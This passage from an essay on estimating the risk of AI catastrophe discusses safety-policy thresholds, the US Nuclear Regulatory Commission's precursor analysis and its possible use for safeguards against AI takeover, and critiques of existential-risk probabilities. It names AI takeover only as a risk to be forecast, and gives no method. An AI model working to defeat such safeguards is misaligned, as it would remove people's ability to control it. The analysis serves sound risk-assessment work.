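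Someone still has to judge where to set a threshold, and one that makes sense if the risk is 20% may look far too strict if it is 0.12%. A threshold also treats a model just below it very differently from one just above. Applying a threshold can also require a forecast of AI capabilities, even when it requires no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, and it applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what its current models had done.

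The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recalculates the probability of reactor core damage after incidents at nuclear power plants. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, start with a model of the ways the plant's core could be damaged. They mark the equipment that failed in the incident as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculate the chance that the incident would have ended in core damage.

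Suppose, with invented numbers, that damage to a reactor core requires two pumps to fail, each with a 1% chance, and the operators then to miss the problem, with a 10% chance. The probability of damage is 1 in 100,000. If one pump fails, the probability for that incident is 1 in 1,000, even though the other pump worked and nobody was hurt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an incident as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The Commission's analysts estimated that this added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

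An AI forecaster can do the same calculation with the worked network. If an incident showed that safeguards were not ready, the estimated risk would rise from 3.7% to 9%. The model and method exist before the incident, so nobody can choose them to suit the outcome. The calculation also shows how much a near miss should change the estimate, which is more useful than calling it alarming or reassuring.

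But the Commission's numbers are based on decades of records for pumps, valves and generators in similar plants. No such records exist for the safeguards that might stop an AI takeover. The method suits cyberattacks best, because analysts can count how often each defence fails. For takeover, its results would mostly reflect the judgments that analysts put into the model.

### Are the numbers reliable enough to use?

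In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as an insurer does, or with a well-tested theory. Human extinction by AI has no past cases, and nobody has a theory that predicts its probability. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for governments to act on it when informed people disagree so much.

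They also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events. A calculation supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none of them happens, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by only 1.2 to 1. About 250 such disasters would have to not happen before the ratio reached 10 to 1. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks tenfold for a whole career and not score noticeably worse.

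One reply is that governments can't avoid the question, because a decision to restrict AI, or not to, makes sense only if the risk is above or below some level, even if nobody writes that level down. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by preferring policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks meet that standard, but an expensive pause in AI development probably doesn't, so the disagreement about the risk estimate remains for that decision.

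Another reply is that changes in an estimate can be more reliable than its level. In the worked network, the milestone roughly doubled the estimated risk whatever the forecaster assumed about the chance of catastrophe without safeguards. The averaging rule can also expose contradictions between estimates that nobody can check against the world. These are good reasons to use probabilities to keep one's reasoning consistent, but they give much weaker support to a policy that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 10%, since consistent estimates can still be far from the truth.

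Near-term indicators are more promising, because people can score forecasts of them. Most of the questions from the 2023 project will be answered by the end of 2030, and the answers will show whether the sceptics or the worried participants predicted the decade better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect whom to trust about 2100. The 2022 tournament gives some reason for doubt, because short-run accuracy there had almost no link with views on the long-run risks.
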